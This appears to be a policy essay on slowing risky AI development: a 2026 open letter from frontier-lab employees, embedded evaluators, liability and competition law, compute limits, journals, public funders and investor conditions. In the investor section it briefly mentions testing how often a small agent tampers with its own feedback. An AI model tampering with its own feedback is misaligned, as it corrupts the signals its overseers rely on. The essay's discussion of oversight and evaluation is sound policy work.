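In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They want society to have the option to "buy time", and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

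They have a good reason to ask governments for help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they think no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which helped write the statement, said pacing was "in everyone's interest".

The statement concerns frontier companies that use AI to do AI research. A dozen people designing a new learning algorithm by hand would not be at the frontier or automating their research, so tools built for those companies could easily miss them. Still, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison lists Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. Sutskever heads Safe Superintelligence, which probably needs a new learning algorithm, so the head of one such company has endorsed the general idea.

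Independent evaluators could also work inside AI companies, where they would see projects that outsiders miss. They would be especially useful at a laboratory with a new paradigm, because they could watch the system develop before outsiders had heard of it. AMI Labs or Ineffable could invite them in now, without waiting for a law.

Governments could help companies slow down together by promising not to prosecute them under competition law for cooperating on safety. Byrnes thinks that would help a little, and perhaps changes to liability law would too. Liability has the advantage of applying to any paradigm at any scale. But a start-up and its insurers can pay for only a limited amount of damage, and nobody could sue if AI caused human extinction.

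### What happens when computing is scarce

Limits on computing power could also push researchers towards the paradigm Byrnes fears. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that AI governance would bring AGI closer, because companies that could not train bigger models would have to invent better ones.

DeepSeek's efficient models, built under American export controls, give this idea some support. But companies have reasons to save money even when chips are plentiful, so it's hard to tell how much of DeepSeek's progress came from the controls. Limits on computing power could also delay some discoveries, as Gundlach and colleagues warned.

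A limit therefore slows the search for the next paradigm if researchers need large experiments to find it. If they need only a few chips and a good idea, the limit won't stop them and may lead more researchers to join the search. Suppose ten groups are searching and the expected wait is ten years. If a limit on LLMs led ten more equally good groups to join them, the expected wait would fall to five years.

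A limit on computing would also delay dangerous LLMs, and that benefit could far outweigh this loss if LLMs would otherwise become dangerous first. Someone who shares Byrnes's view that LLMs will never become dangerous has little reason to want the limit. Another reader wondered whether hype about LLMs might be useful, since it keeps talented people working on them.

### Journals, public funders and investors

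Journals have the least influence, because AI researchers usually post a paper online before any editor sees it. Even in biology, where editors have more influence, journals have struggled to hold results back. In 2011, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind the following spring, and the journals published both papers with their methods.

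Public funders can do more, because they decide before the work begins. From 2014 to 2017, the American government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. A funder of brain research could ask applicants whether their results would help someone build a learning algorithm, or give more money to research on the brain's innate drives, which Byrnes thinks matter most for safety. Either policy would affect only people who need the grant, so scientists funded by companies or other countries could continue.

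Private money matters even if Byrnes is right that training would need little computing power, because researchers cost far more than the training run. A team of thirty paid $500,000 each costs $15 million a year, more than a thousand times the $13,000 he guesses for computing. A few gifted people could work on the problem without pay, but most people now working on it full-time have employers with financial backers.

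AMI Labs and Ineffable depend on a few investors. These investors could release their money in stages and require a safety test before each payment, such as an outside measurement of how often a small agent tampers with its own feedback. They could also insist on embedded evaluators, or on a review before the company published a more efficient learning method. The British government, which has invested in Ineffable through Sovereign AI, could ask for these terms as a shareholder without passing a law. Nvidia, which has invested in AMI Labs, also makes the chips that most AI developers want.

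But investors usually want companies to move quickly, and a founder who dislikes one investor's conditions can look for another investor. The conditions would work best if several large investors adopted the same ones, and they would have to do so before a company needed more money. If Ineffable spent $400 million a year, for example, its $1.1 billion would last less than three years. An impressive result before then would bring in new investors, and the company could choose the least demanding ones.
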